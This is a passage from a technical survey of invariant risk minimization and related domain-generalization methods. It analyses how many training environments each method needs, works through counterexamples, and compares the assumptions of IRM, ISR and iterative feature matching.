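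IRM can succeed here all the same. Subtracting the orthogonality condition of the first environment from each of the others removes u and leaves m − 1 equations in x₂:

x₂ · (Bᵉ − B¹)x₂ = x₂ · (bᵉ − b¹).

If m is at least q + 2, these equations have no non-zero solution for almost all matrices Bᵉ, by a dimension count like the one behind Theorem 10. Every invariant predictor then ignores the spurious features, and minimizing the training loss over these predictors gives γ. IRM therefore succeeds, as in Example 1, even though general position fails here for every useful degree.

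The first violation does not require Z₁ and Z₂ to be uncorrelated. If the spurious features are effects of the label, they correlate with Z₁, but the first c coordinates of gᵉ(v) at (x₁, 0) are still Ax₁ in every environment. General position therefore fails at every degree up to c − 1. It can still hold at degree c, the degree needed for a representation that keeps exactly the invariant features, if the remaining moments vary freely. But the version of the theorem for unknown rank, which uses 2d environments, does not apply when the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment.

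### Near-violations and the comparison with faithfulness

Researchers in causal discovery, who infer causal graphs from data, have long made a similar assumption, that the distribution is faithful to the graph. This means that its only conditional independences are those the graph implies. In a graph with three variables, X₁ may affect X₃ directly, with strength a₁₃, and also through X₂, with strength a₁₂a₂₃. If X₁ has variance 1, the covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃. When the two paths cancel exactly, X₁ and X₃ are uncorrelated even though X₁ causes X₃.

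Perhaps the most common defence of the faithfulness assumption, described in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012), is that the parameters that violate it have measure zero, so any prior with a density gives them probability zero. Theorem 10 provides the same kind of defence for general position.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, showed how little this defence is worth with finite data. A small correlation looks like zero in a small sample, so algorithms that test for independence need every correlation that the graph does not force to zero, including those conditional on other variables, to exceed some threshold λ. Consistency results allow λ to shrink roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, which makes 0.01 a natural value for 10,000 observations. With unit noise variances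 and causal coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, Uhler and colleagues proved that the share of models with p variables that violate the stronger condition is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

when the graph is a tree. For ten variables and λ = 0.01 this is about 9%. Their corresponding bound for a graph with a single loop (ignoring the direction of the arrows) is 37%. For a graph in which one variable affects another through eight intermediates, it is above 99.9%, because so many combinations of paths can nearly cancel.

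In simulations for *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 random linear models with ten variables and compared the results of independence tests with the true graphs. Apparent violations of faithfulness were very common, but violations of a much weaker condition, which is enough to control false discoveries, were rare. This suggests that how restrictive such an assumption is in practice depends heavily on how many coincidences it excludes.

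These percentages are for correlations in causal graphs and do not carry over to general position, but the same problem arises there. In Example 1, the least-squares fits put weights of 0.909 and 0.952 on X₂ in the environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, respectively. With about 270 observations per environment, this difference is twice its standard error. If the second environment had σ² = 10.1 instead, general position of degree 2 would still hold, but the weights would differ by 0.0008, and it would take about a million observations per environment for the difference to be twice its standard error.

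A random split of one dataset is a more extreme case, which Arjovsky and colleagues give as an example of environments without diversity because all the parts follow the same distribution. Sampling noise still makes the parts' sample moments slightly different. For Gaussian data with enough observations in each part, these differences put the sample moments in general position with probability one, provided the number of parts exceeds the bound. Checking the exact condition on sample moments therefore can't show whether the environments' underlying distributions differ.

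General position has one advantage over faithfulness. Each environment beyond the required number adds r to the codimension of the set of violations, so near-violations become rarer as environments accumulate, whereas in Uhler and colleagues' bounds near-violations of faithfulness become more common as variables are added. But this advantage holds only if each new environment varies freely, so twenty hospitals with the same scanner and the same kind of patients add little.

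### Environments drawn at random

Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2023), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, connect the two assumptions and try to do without both. Their first example has cancelling paths:

X₂ = X₁ + noise,  X₃ = aX₁ + bX₂ + noise,  Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise,

where X₁ and all the noise terms are independent with variance 1, and environments differ in a and b. The correct predictor is X₂ + X₃. The regression of Y on X₁ alone has coefficient 1 + a + b, so if a = −b in every training environment, X₁ also appears invariant. In a new environment with a = b = 1, its coefficient would be 3. (The paper names X₂ as the feature that appears invariant, but the coefficient on X₂ alone is 1 + b/2 when a = −b, which changes with b.)

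This also violates general position. At the predictor Ŷ = X₁, the first coordinate of gᵉ(v) is zero in every training environment, so the vectors span at most two of the three dimensions and general position fails at degree 1 for every m. The training loss would still rule out X₁, whose squared error is 2 + (1 + b)², compared with 1 for the correct predictor. Parulekar and colleagues do not use the training loss because they want a guarantee for every representation that passes the invariance test.

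The second example is a chain of variables X₁, …, Xₙ that ends in the label. X₁ is always 1. In each environment, each later variable is set to zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise copies its predecessor. A single zero makes the label zero, so X₁ appears to have a fixed relation to the label, with coefficient 0. This relation fails only in an environment where no variable is set to zero, which occurs with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about one in a million for a chain of 21 variables. A guarantee for every possible environment would need a number of training environments that grows exponentially with n.

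Parulekar and colleagues therefore ask for invariance in most new environments instead of all. They assume that training and test environments are independent draws from the same distribution. This is the approach of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, applied to environments instead of single observations. A representation counts as approximately invariant in an environment if, with a fixed head, the gradient of the risk with respect to the head has length at most ε.

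With the head fixed, a representation Φ can be tested in each environment separately, so it divides the environments into those where it passes and those where it fails. The squared length of the gradient is a polynomial of degree four in the entries of Φ, with coefficients that depend on the environment. If the representation only selects and weights inputs, Φ is diagonal with d free entries, and the polynomial has on the order of d⁴ terms. A general matrix has d² entries, which gives on the order of d⁸ terms. The number of terms bounds the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many distinct divisions are possible, and the VC dimension determines how many environments are enough.

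| Representations and environments covered | Sufficient number of environments, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Feature selection, any change that leaves the label's dependence on its causes intact | (d⁴ + log(1/δ)) / δ′ |
| General linear representations, possibly of mixed inputs | (d⁸ + log(1/δ)) / δ′ |
| Feature selection, k fixed variables set to new values | (k⁴ + log(1/δ)) / δ′ |
| Feature selection, new coefficients for k fixed variables with at most p causes each | (p⁴ᵏ + log(1/δ)) / δ′ |

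With this many training environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over their draw: any representation that is approximately invariant in all of them is also approximately invariant in a new environment with probability at least 1 − δ′. The paper's formula is stronger because it requires all such representations to be approximately invariant in the new environment simultaneously. The VC argument supports only the version for one representation at a time, but this is enough for a representation chosen after training, which is the case an engineer needs.

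For ten inputs and δ′ = 0.05, leaving out the constant, the bounds are 200,000 environments for feature selection and two billion for a general linear representation. General position needs at most 20. (Parulekar and colleagues say that Arjovsky and colleagues require on the order of d² environments, but the number in Assumption 8 is linear in d.) But the result for general representations does not restrict the moment matrices. It requires only that some linear map recover the causes of the label from the observed inputs, and it permits hidden variables elsewhere in the system.

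In practice far fewer environments may be enough. Parulekar and colleagues simulated a system of seven variables with interventions on three of them, using 3 to 20 training environments of 200,000 observations each. Most sets of features that looked invariant in training stayed invariant in a large share of 100 new environments from the same distribution, while the regression on the pooled data almost never did. The share was lower when the new environments came from a distribution in which the signs of the causal coefficients flipped at random.

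The guarantee is weaker than Theorem 9 in three ways. It allows failures in rare environments, so X₁ counts as a success in the chain, where it fails only once in 2ⁿ⁻¹ draws. It concerns invariance rather than accuracy, so a representation that maps every input to zero qualifies. It also does not extend to environments outside the distribution that produced the training ones. In the altered version of Example 1, where only the variance of X₁ changes, it holds for the pair (X₁, X₂) even though that pair has infinite OOD risk. The guarantee is therefore strongest when new environments resemble the training ones, although invariance is least needed in that case.

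Researchers can sometimes ensure that environments are sampled at random, for example by drawing hospitals from a national register, but they cannot ensure that the environments' moment matrices are in general position. Random sampling also permits a simpler test for a predictor that is already fixed. If the predictor fails in more than 5% of environments, the probability that it passes in all of 59 randomly drawn environments is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. An engineer can therefore test the final model on 59 randomly drawn hospitals that were set aside from training, and 59 are enough whatever the number of inputs. The result applies to the hospitals on that register but not to those in another country.

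## How many training environments are needed?

The general-position and random-sampling bounds do not give the number of environments needed by the IRM objective, which also uses the training loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed IRM in a Gaussian model of classification and found that it needs about one environment for every spurious feature. Other methods need far fewer environments in the same model, sometimes only two, because they assume more about the invariant features.

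### The Gaussian classification model

The label Y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the features are independent Gaussians:

Z₁ ~ Gaussian(Yμ₀, σ₀²I),  Z₂ ~ Gaussian(Yμₑ, σₑ²I)

Only μₑ and σₑ² depend on the environment e, and all q spurious features share the variance σₑ². The engineer observes X = S(Z₁, Z₂), where S is an injective matrix, and has unlimited data from each of m environments.

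Suppose a Gaussian feature has mean a when Y = +1, mean −a when Y = −1, and variance s in both cases. The log-odds of the label are then 2a/s times the feature, plus the constant log(η/(1 − η)), so the optimal head depends on the environment only through the ratio a/s. Most results in this model use this fact. For example, if a feature's mean and variance both double, its optimal head stays the same, and the feature satisfies the IRM constraint even though its distribution has changed.

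Rosenfeld and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that if m > q, then under mild non-degeneracy conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero head ignores the spurious features. If m ≤ q and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM then selects a predictor that uses spurious features, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They also extend these results to several later objectives, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments.

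To prove the second part, Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a direction p of unit length in the space of spurious features such that

p · μₑ = κσₑ² in every training environment,

where κ is a fixed number. These are m linear equations in q unknowns, so they have a solution when m ≤ q and the means are linearly independent. The feature p · Z₂ then has mean κσₑ² and variance σₑ², and its optimal coefficient is 2κ everywhere. Since Z₁ and Z₂ are independent given the label, their contributions to the log-odds add up. A single head on the pair (Z₁, p · Z₂) is therefore optimal in every training environment, and it has more information about the label than any head on Z₁ alone.

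### A worked example with two spurious features

For q = 2, with spurious means (1, 0) and (0, 1) and variances 1 and 2, the equations give p = (1, 2)/√5 and κ = 1/√5. The table shows how this direction behaves in the two training environments and a possible third.

| Spurious mean μₑ | Variance σₑ² | Mean of p · Z₂ | Variance of p · Z₂ | Optimal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/√5 | 1 | 2/√5 |
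| (0, 1) | 2 | 2/√5 | 2 | 2/√5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/√5 | 1 | 6/√5 |

The mean and variance both double from the first environment to the second, so the coefficient does not change. Suppose there is also one invariant feature, Z₁, with mean 1 and variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. A classifier that uses only Z₁ is correct 84.1% of the time in any environment. Adding p · Z₂ raises this to 86.3% in one training environment and 88.2% in the other. In a new environment with spurious mean (0, −10) and variance 2, the larger classifier is correct 0.6% of the time.

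The construction fails in the third environment in the table, where the optimal coefficient is three times as large. With all three environments and the invariant feature above, no false predictor remains, so IRM recovers the optimal invariant predictor.

### Why q + 1 environments may not be enough

The proof of the first part of Theorem 5.1 has a gap when the number of environments m is exactly q + 1. One of its non-degeneracy conditions requires a ratio to differ between at least two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues compute this ratio for an environment by writing its spurious mean as a linear combination of the other environments' spurious means. But q + 1 vectors in general position in q dimensions satisfy only one linear relation, which gives the same ratio for every environment, so the condition never holds when m = q + 1.

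The gap matters because the conclusion can be false. Suppose there is one invariant feature, Z₁, with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature, Z₂. Z₂ has mean 3 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 4 and variance 2 in the second. The feature 2Z₁ + Z₂ then has mean 5 and variance 5 in the first environment, and mean 6 and variance 6 in the second, so its optimal coefficient is 2 in both. With balanced labels, its accuracy is 98.7% in the first and 99.3% in the second, compared with 84.1% for Z₁, so IRM does not return Z₁. If the mean of Z₂ becomes −4 with variance 2, the accuracy of 2Z₁ + Z₂ falls to 21%.

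Nearby values of the means and variances have a similar false solution, so the exceptions at q + 1 do not have measure zero. For some other values, such as spurious means of 1 and 3 with the variances still 1 and 2, no false solution exists and IRM succeeds.

With one more environment the theorem is safe. Write the representation as Φ(X) = AZ₁ + BZ₂. A head w is optimal in environment e when

(σ₀²AAᵀ + σₑ²BBᵀ)w = 2(Aμ₀ + Bμₑ),

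and moving everything that depends on the environment to the left gives

σₑ²BBᵀw − 2Bμₑ = 2Aμ₀ − σ₀²AAᵀw.

The right-hand side is the same vector in every environment, so the equation is linear in q + 2 numbers: σₑ², the q entries of μₑ, and the constant 1. If the lists of these numbers from q + 2 environments are linearly independent, every coefficient in the equation, including B, must be zero, and the representation ignores the spurious features. So q + 2 environments, not q + 1, are sufficient for IRM in this model, apart from exceptions of measure zero.

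### Comparison with the general-position bound

A representation that keeps exactly the invariant features has r = c, so general position requires the number of environments m to exceed d − r + d/r = q + 1 + q/c. The table compares the smallest such m with the q + 2 environments of the Gaussian model.

| Invariant features c | Spurious features q | General position at r = c | Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|---|
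| 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 34 |

The two requirements are the same when there are fewer spurious features than invariant ones. Otherwise general position requires more environments, and the gap grows with q/c. In the Gaussian model, the distribution of the invariant features given the label is fixed, so a false predictor has less freedom to adapt to the environments. Theorem 9 also concerns a different setting, regression with additive noise, so the table compares only the counts.

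More importantly, Theorem 9 gives no result below its bound, whereas Theorem 5.1 proves that if m ≤ q and the spurious means are linearly independent, the global optimum of the IRM objective always uses spurious features.

### Predictors that use only spurious features

A predictor could use spurious features and still be nearly correct, if it gave them little weight. Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues rules out this comfort. With m ≤ q and linearly independent means, the feature p · Z₂ on its own satisfies the IRM constraint. It also has a lower classification error than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

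κσₑ > ‖μ₀‖/σ₀,

provided that the classes are not too unbalanced. Both sides are ratios of a mean to a standard deviation, the left for p · Z₂ and the right for the best combination of invariant features.

In the worked example, the left-hand side is 0.45 in one environment and 0.63 in the other. The spurious feature alone gives accuracies of 67.3% and 73.6%, while the invariant features would give 65.5% if their ratio were 0.4. Multiplying the spurious means by five raises the spurious feature's accuracies to 98.7% and 99.9%.

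Each new environment adds an equation that p has to satisfy, which can lower κ but never raise it, so the condition in Theorem 5.3 becomes harder to meet. In toy examples with various dimensions and variances, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the condition typically held until m was on the order of q − c. With few invariant features, this is close to the point where IRM starts to work anyway.

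Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained IRM on simulated data with c = 3 and q = 6. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and the spurious features allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations with the label persisted. For the test, they reversed the sign of the spurious means. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM, and with more than six it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. In some runs it found the invariant solution with exactly six. They conjecture that the false solution with six environments is a single point, which the optimiser can easily miss. The false solutions at q + 1 may be hard to find for the same reason. They did only five runs, and training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty and learning rate carefully.

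### When does the lower bound apply to other methods?

The false feature in the worked example has mean 1/√5 and variance 1 in one environment, and both are twice as large in the other. Two explanations fit these data equally well. The feature may be spurious, with a mean and variance that happen to change in proportion. Or it may be invariant, with a distribution that shifts while its relation to the label stays fixed, as when one hospital sees a wider range of patients than another. The best predictor for new environments ignores the feature in the first case and uses it in the second.

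If we assume only that the label has a fixed relation to the invariant features, no algorithm can tell these cases apart, so the impossibility result for m ≤ q applies to every method. The Gaussian model also fixes the distribution of the invariant features given the label, which excludes the second explanation. IRM does not use this extra information, so its lower bound does not carry over to methods that do.

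### Recovering the invariant subspace from means

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the extra assumption directly. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, has four steps.

1. In each environment, average the inputs that have the label +1. The result is S(μ₀, μₑ).
2. Apply principal component analysis to these m averages, to find the directions in which they vary.
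3. Project all inputs onto the c directions in which the averages do not vary.
4. Fit an ordinary linear classifier to the pooled, projected data.

Subtracting one average from another cancels the invariant features and leaves S(0, μₑ − μₑ′). The differences therefore lie in the q-dimensional subspace to which S maps the spurious features. If the means μₑ are affinely independent (no mean is a combination of the others with weights that sum to one), q + 1 environments give q linearly independent differences. These span the subspace, so projecting onto its orthogonal complement removes every spurious feature.

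ISR-Mean solves the earlier counterexample, in which the two environments have spurious means 3 and 4 and the difference between their averages points along Z₂. ISR-Mean returns Z₁, whereas IRM returns 2Z₁ + Z₂ from the same data. ISR-Mean also avoids IRM's non-convex optimisation because it uses an eigenvalue decomposition and a convex fit, and standard algorithms can find global solutions to both.

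With fewer than q + 1 environments, some spurious directions remain after the projection. In the worked example with two environments, the means (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ only along (1, −1). The direction (1, 1)/√2 has the same mean, 1/√2, in both environments, so ISR-Mean cannot distinguish it from an invariant feature.

Zhou and colleagues arrive at the same count in their linear Gaussian model. They sum the products (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ over all pairs of environments, and their diversity criterion requires the resulting matrix to have full rank. Its rank is at most m − 1, so at least q + 1 environments are needed. ISR-Mean decomposes the same matrix, up to a constant. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue measures how much the μₑ vary along the spurious direction in which they vary least. Adding environments that all shift the same few features increases this eigenvalue little, and Zhou and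 colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

ISR-Mean can fail when its assumption about the invariant features doesn't hold. Suppose one hospital admits patients with more advanced pneumonia, so the signs of disease in their X-rays are stronger on average. The relation between signs and diagnosis could still be the same as elsewhere, in which case IRM would accept the feature. ISR-Mean might discard it as spurious because the class average has shifted. Since ISR-Mean always keeps c directions, it might then keep a spurious one instead.

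### Recovering it from covariances

The second algorithm of Wang and colleagues, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments. It takes the covariance matrix of the inputs with label +1 in each environment and subtracts one from the other. The contribution of the invariant features cancels, which leaves

(σ₁² − σ₂²)S₂S₂ᵀ,

where S₂ consists of the q columns of S that multiply Z₂. If the variances differ, this matrix has rank q, and its column space is exactly the spurious subspace. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in ISR-Mean: project onto the c directions with eigenvalue zero and fit a classifier. In the worked example the variances are 1 and 2, so ISR-Cov succeeds with the two environments that defeat both IRM and ISR-Mean. No method could manage with one, because a single environment contains no information about what varies.

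Two environments are enough because the model gives all spurious features a common variance, so a single change in that variance exposes all of them. In a more general model, the difference between the two spurious covariance matrices would need full rank. ISR-Cov would miss a spurious feature whose mean differs between the environments but whose variance does not. It would also miss a whole group of spurious features if the environments changed only the others. The cancellation also requires any correlation between invariant and spurious features, among inputs with the same label, to be the same in both environments.

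With finite data, σ₁² and σ₂² must also differ enough for the non-zero eigenvalues to stand out from sampling noise. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a version that repeats the subtraction for many pairs of environments and averages the resulting subspaces.

In their synthetic tests, with c = q = 5 and 10,000 observations per environment, ISR-Mean needed six environments to match a classifier that uses only the invariant features. ISR-Cov needed two in the variants where the variances differ. IRM needed more than six in the benchmark where all variances are equal. With equal variances, subtracting the invariance condition for one environment from that for another gives B(μₑ − μₑ′) = 0, so B must be zero once there are q + 1 affinely independent means. An exact solution of IRM would therefore have succeeded with six environments, so the need for more must come from finite samples, the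 gradient penalty or the optimiser.

### More classes, and regression

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to k classes. With m environments, the differences between environments within one class give up to m − 1 spurious directions, and different classes can give different directions. Together they can span all q spurious dimensions if k(m − 1) ≥ q, so ISR-Multiclass needs ⌈q/k⌉ + 1 environments. With 100 spurious features and ten classes, this is 11 environments instead of 101. In the binary model, the second class adds no new directions because the means for Y = −1 are the means for Y = +1 with the sign reversed.

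The proof of this result needs the differences between environments, within each class, to span q dimensions. The paper instead assumes that the spurious means themselves span enough dimensions, which is slightly too weak because two identical environments can satisfy it. For example, let q = 2 and k = 2, with mean (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other in both environments. The means span both dimensions, but the algorithm has no differences between environments to use.

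Regression has no classes, so ISR-Regression averages all the inputs in each environment and otherwise proceeds like ISR-Mean. It needs q + 1 environments and assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution in all of them. In the paper's model, Y is an exact linear function of Z₁, and Z₂ is a linear function of Z₁ that differs between environments.

In that model, however, ordinary least squares on the pooled data recovers the correct predictor whenever the theorem applies. The correct predictor has zero error. Any other predictor with zero error would need a combination of spurious features whose mean is the same in every environment, which is impossible with q + 1 affinely independent means. Independent noise in Y would not change this, because Z₂ adds no information about Y beyond Z₁.

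ISR-Regression is more useful when the spurious features are effects of Y, a case that the paper's theorem does not cover. Least squares uses these features, whereas ISR-Regression removes them as long as their means vary enough across environments. In Example 1, every variable has mean zero in both environments, so the means contain no information about which feature is spurious, and ISR-Regression fails on a problem that IRM solves.

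### Matching features in rounds

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that all spurious features share one variance. Each environment has its own spurious covariance matrix, the sum of a bounded part that an adversary may choose and a random part GₑGₑᵀ, where the entries of Gₑ are independent standard Gaussians. This follows smoothed analysis, which studies worst-case problems after a small random disturbance. Here the disturbance makes coincidences between environments unlikely.

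Their algorithm, iterative feature matching (IFM), divides the environments into separate groups and uses one group per round. In each round, it looks for a projection under which the second moments of the features, given the label, are the same in every environment of the group. Among these projections, it chooses one with the most dimensions, to avoid losing invariant features. It then applies the next round to the projected data, and stops when c dimensions are left. Finally, it trains an ordinary classifier on those dimensions.

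A false projection has to make the spurious features look alike in several environments at once, which gets harder as it retains more of them. Chen and colleagues prove that, with q spurious dimensions and up to logarithmic factors, no projection can retain k of them and still match more than about q/k environments. A small group of environments is therefore enough to halve the number of spurious dimensions, and about log q rounds of halving remove them all.

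The proof depends on the separate groups. An algorithm that used all the environments at once might find a projection tailored to every one of them. IFM fixes each projection before using the next group, so that group's random disturbances are independent of the projection.

Chen and colleagues describe the total number of environments as order log q, which leaves out logarithmic factors in the size of each group. With the factors from their main lemma included, the total is closer to order (log q)². They also leave the constants unspecified, so the theorem does not give a usable number for, say, q = 32. It does show that the number of environments can grow far more slowly than the number of spurious features.

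The random covariances do not help IRM. Chen and colleagues show that, if m ≤ q and the spurious means are linearly independent, some feature u · Z₂ with non-zero u has the same optimal coefficient in every training environment. For each environment, the vectors u for which this coefficient equals 2 form an ellipsoid through the origin in q-dimensional space. In the typical case, q such ellipsoids meet in an even number of points. The origin is one of these, so they also meet at some non-zero u. A limiting argument covers the remaining cases. As in the simpler model, adding u · Z₂ to Z₁ lowers the training risk, so IRM selects the pair over Z₁ alone.

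Their result for ERM, by contrast, is that any linear classifier whose accuracy exceeds a threshold in every training environment does no better than chance when the spurious means change sign. For example, if the invariant features allow an accuracy of 69% and no combination of features has a lower variance than the invariant ones, the threshold is 84%. The proof works for any m, although Chen and colleagues state the result for m ≤ q. More environments make it harder for a classifier to exceed the threshold in all of them.

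In simulations with c = 3, q = 32 and between 3 and 15 environments, IFM had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. Chen and colleagues also tested feature matching with 12 environments of handwritten digits, adding a row of 28 noise pixels whose average depends on the digit in training but not in the test. A three-layer network reached 56.0% with ERM and 56.1% with IRM. Matching the means and covariances of the last layer's features gave 65.2%. Matching all three layers gave 75.5% with separate groups of environments, as the proof requires, and 77.9% with all environments at every layer.

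IFM uses more environments than its own model requires. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues present an algorithm that needs only two and, much like ISR-Cov, subtracts one class covariance from another. They call it extremely brittle because it relies on the exact form of the model, and they prefer feature matching because it also works with neural networks. The choice between a method that needs log q environments and one that needs two therefore depends partly on how closely the data are expected to fit the Gaussian model.

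### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, count the environments needed to recover all the latent factors, their causal graph and the mixing matrix, a different goal from those above. The data are a linear mixture of latent factors that cause one another, and there is no label. Each environment is an experiment that sets some of the factors to a constant, and the researcher does not know which. If each experiment affects only one factor, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of factors. If experiments can affect several at once, a number of order log(c + q) is enough for c + q factors.

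The main condition is that the set of environments affecting one factor must not contain the set affecting any other factor. Seven environments allow 35 different sets of three, none of which contains another, so seven can be enough for 35 factors. Lee and colleagues also require an environment without interventions and data with two different patterns of noise variances, which this count leaves out.

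They point out that on the order of log(c + q) environments are necessary even if the researcher observes all the factors and knows the targets. This does not contradict the result for ISR-Cov, which recovers one subspace and leaves the causal graph unknown. After recovering the factors, an engineer would still have to find out which have a stable relation to the label. Hospitals and countries also seldom differ as cleanly as these experiments do.

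Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that environments are drawn at random from some distribution and that some classifier in a given class has an error of at most τ − α in all of them. They assume nothing about invariance. They seek a classifier whose error is at most τ in all but a small share of new environments. Their domain shattering dimension is the largest number of environments that the classifiers can divide in every possible way into those with error below τ − α and those with error above τ. It determines how many training environments are needed, up to logarithmic factors.

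For classifiers of VC dimension D, this dimension is at most of order D log(1/α), and some families of environments reach that order. A linear classifier on d inputs has D = d + 1, so for a fixed share of failures the number of environments grows roughly linearly with d. Parulekar and colleagues' bound for feature selection, which guarantees invariance instead of accuracy, grows with d⁴. The dimension can be much smaller than the upper bound, and it is 1 if all the environments are sufficiently alike.

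The algorithm of Dwork and colleagues minimises the largest error over the training environments, which is the approach that fails in Example 1. That failure does not contradict the algorithm's guarantee, which covers only new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones.

### The methods compared

The table lists the requirements for linear models with unlimited data. For IRM, general position refers to a representation of rank c.

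| Method | What is assumed the same in every environment | Moments used | Environments needed | What breaks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, general position | The dependence of Y on Z₁, with additive noise | Second moments of the inputs and their products with Y | More than q + 1 + q/c | Second moments that share too much structure |
| IRM, Gaussian model | The distribution of Z₁ given Y, although IRM uses only the log-odds | Class means relative to class covariances | q + 2 suffice, q + 1 sometimes do, q or fewer fail | Spurious means and variances that satisfy an extra linear relation |
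| IFM | The distribution of Z₁ given Y | Second moments within each class | Order log q, up to further logarithmic factors | Spurious covariances without independent random variation |
| ISR-Mean | The mean of Z₁ given Y | Class means | q + 1 | A shift in the class mean of an invariant feature |
| ISR-Cov | The covariance of Z₁ given Y | Class covariances | 2 | A spurious feature with the same variance in both environments |
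| ISR-Multiclass, k classes | The mean of Z₁ given Y | Class means | ⌈q/k⌉ + 1 | Classes whose spurious means shift in the same directions |
| ISR-Regression | The distribution of Z₁ | Means of the inputs | q + 1 | Spurious features whose means do not change |
| Smallest worst-case training error | Only that one classifier has a low error everywhere | None, only error rates | At most order d log(1/α), for a fixed share of failures | New environments from a different distribution |

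## Why can invariance fail even with enough environments?

Results on how many environments IRM needs assume that the method solves its optimisation problem exactly and that the data follow a convenient model. Without these assumptions, IRM can fail however many environments it has. New environments may contain values of the invariant features that never occurred in training. The penalty used in practice is weaker than the invariance condition, so some predictors that are not invariant satisfy it. And when several truly invariant predictors exist, the one with the lowest training loss may not have the lowest OOD risk.

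### New values of the invariant features

Theorem 9 allows new inputs to lie far outside the training data, but it relies on a numerical label. A class label contains less information because it indicates only which side of a boundary an input is on.

Ahuja and colleagues study this problem in a linear classification model. The label Y is 1 if w*·Z₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, except that it flips with probability ν < 1/2. The flips are independent of all the features, and ν is the same in every environment. The observed input is again X = S(Z₁, Z₂), and here S is invertible.

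Suppose there are two invariant features and no label noise. In every training environment, both features lie between 1 and 3 for one class and between −3 and −1 for the other. The true rule might be that Y = 1 when the sum of the features is at least zero, or that Y = 1 when the first feature plus twice the second is at least zero. Both rules give the same labels throughout training, but they disagree at (3, −2). Whichever rule an algorithm returns, the other may be true, and the algorithm is then always wrong in an environment concentrated at that point. If Y were the weighted sum itself instead of a class label, the two rules would give 4 and 6 at (2, 2), and the training data would distinguish them.

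Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of this failure in their Theorem 2. If the invariant features are bounded in training and a gap separates the two classes, every deterministic algorithm has an error above ν in some possible environment. The theorem does not contradict the positive results of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because their Gaussian features can take any value and leave no gap between the classes.

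The remedy is to restrict the new environments. Ahuja and colleagues assume support overlap, which means that every value of the invariant features in a new environment already occurs in some training environment, though its frequency can differ greatly. For the cows and camels, every animal shape in a new country would also appear in the training photographs.

Deng and Jia (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this assumption is stronger than necessary. They require only that every linear classifier of the invariant features that is optimal on the pooled training data also be optimal in each new environment. In the example with two features, new inputs at (10, 10) and (−10, −10) satisfy this condition even though they lie far outside the training range, while new inputs at (3, −2) violate it.

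### When the invariant features contain all the information

Support overlap for the invariant features does not make IRM succeed. Ahuja and colleagues show this with an example that has one invariant bit and one spurious bit. The label equals the invariant bit Z₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The spurious bit Z₂ equals Z₁ with probability pᵉ, which is above 1/2 and varies between environments. Consider classifiers that predict 1 when

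a₁(Z₁ − ½) + a₂(Z₂ − ½) ≥ 0.

Every classifier with a₁ > |a₂| makes no errors in training, whatever the values of pᵉ. Since no head can do better than zero error, all these classifiers satisfy the invariance constraint under 0–1 loss, which counts errors. Even infinitely many training environments would not rule any of them out.

These classifiers are harmless if Z₂ is still binary in new environments, but if Z₂ can take new values, any nonzero weight on it can cause errors. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, an input with Z₁ = 0 and Z₂ = 10 gets a score of 4.25 and the wrong label.

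The invariance constraint has no effect here because the invariant feature is fully informative, meaning that once Z₁ is known, the rest of the input contains no further information about the label. In Example 1, by contrast, X₁ is only partially informative because X₂ helps predict the noise in Y. That help varies between environments, which is how IRM detects it. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the invariant features are fully informative in most human-labelled datasets, because annotators look at the animal and ignore the background. Blurred photographs are a possible exception, since annotators may use the background to guess the animal.

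Arjovsky and colleagues remarked that ERM is reasonable when some predictor has zero error in every environment, although it would need data from many environments to cover the possible inputs.

The table gives the results for each combination of conditions. "Works" means that every solution has the lowest possible OOD risk, assuming there are enough environments when the theorems require them. IB-ERM and IB-IRM add an information bottleneck to ERM and IRM.

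| Task | Invariant features | Invariant supports overlap | Spurious supports overlap | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fully or partially informative | No | Yes or no | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | No | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Classification | Partially informative | Yes | No | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
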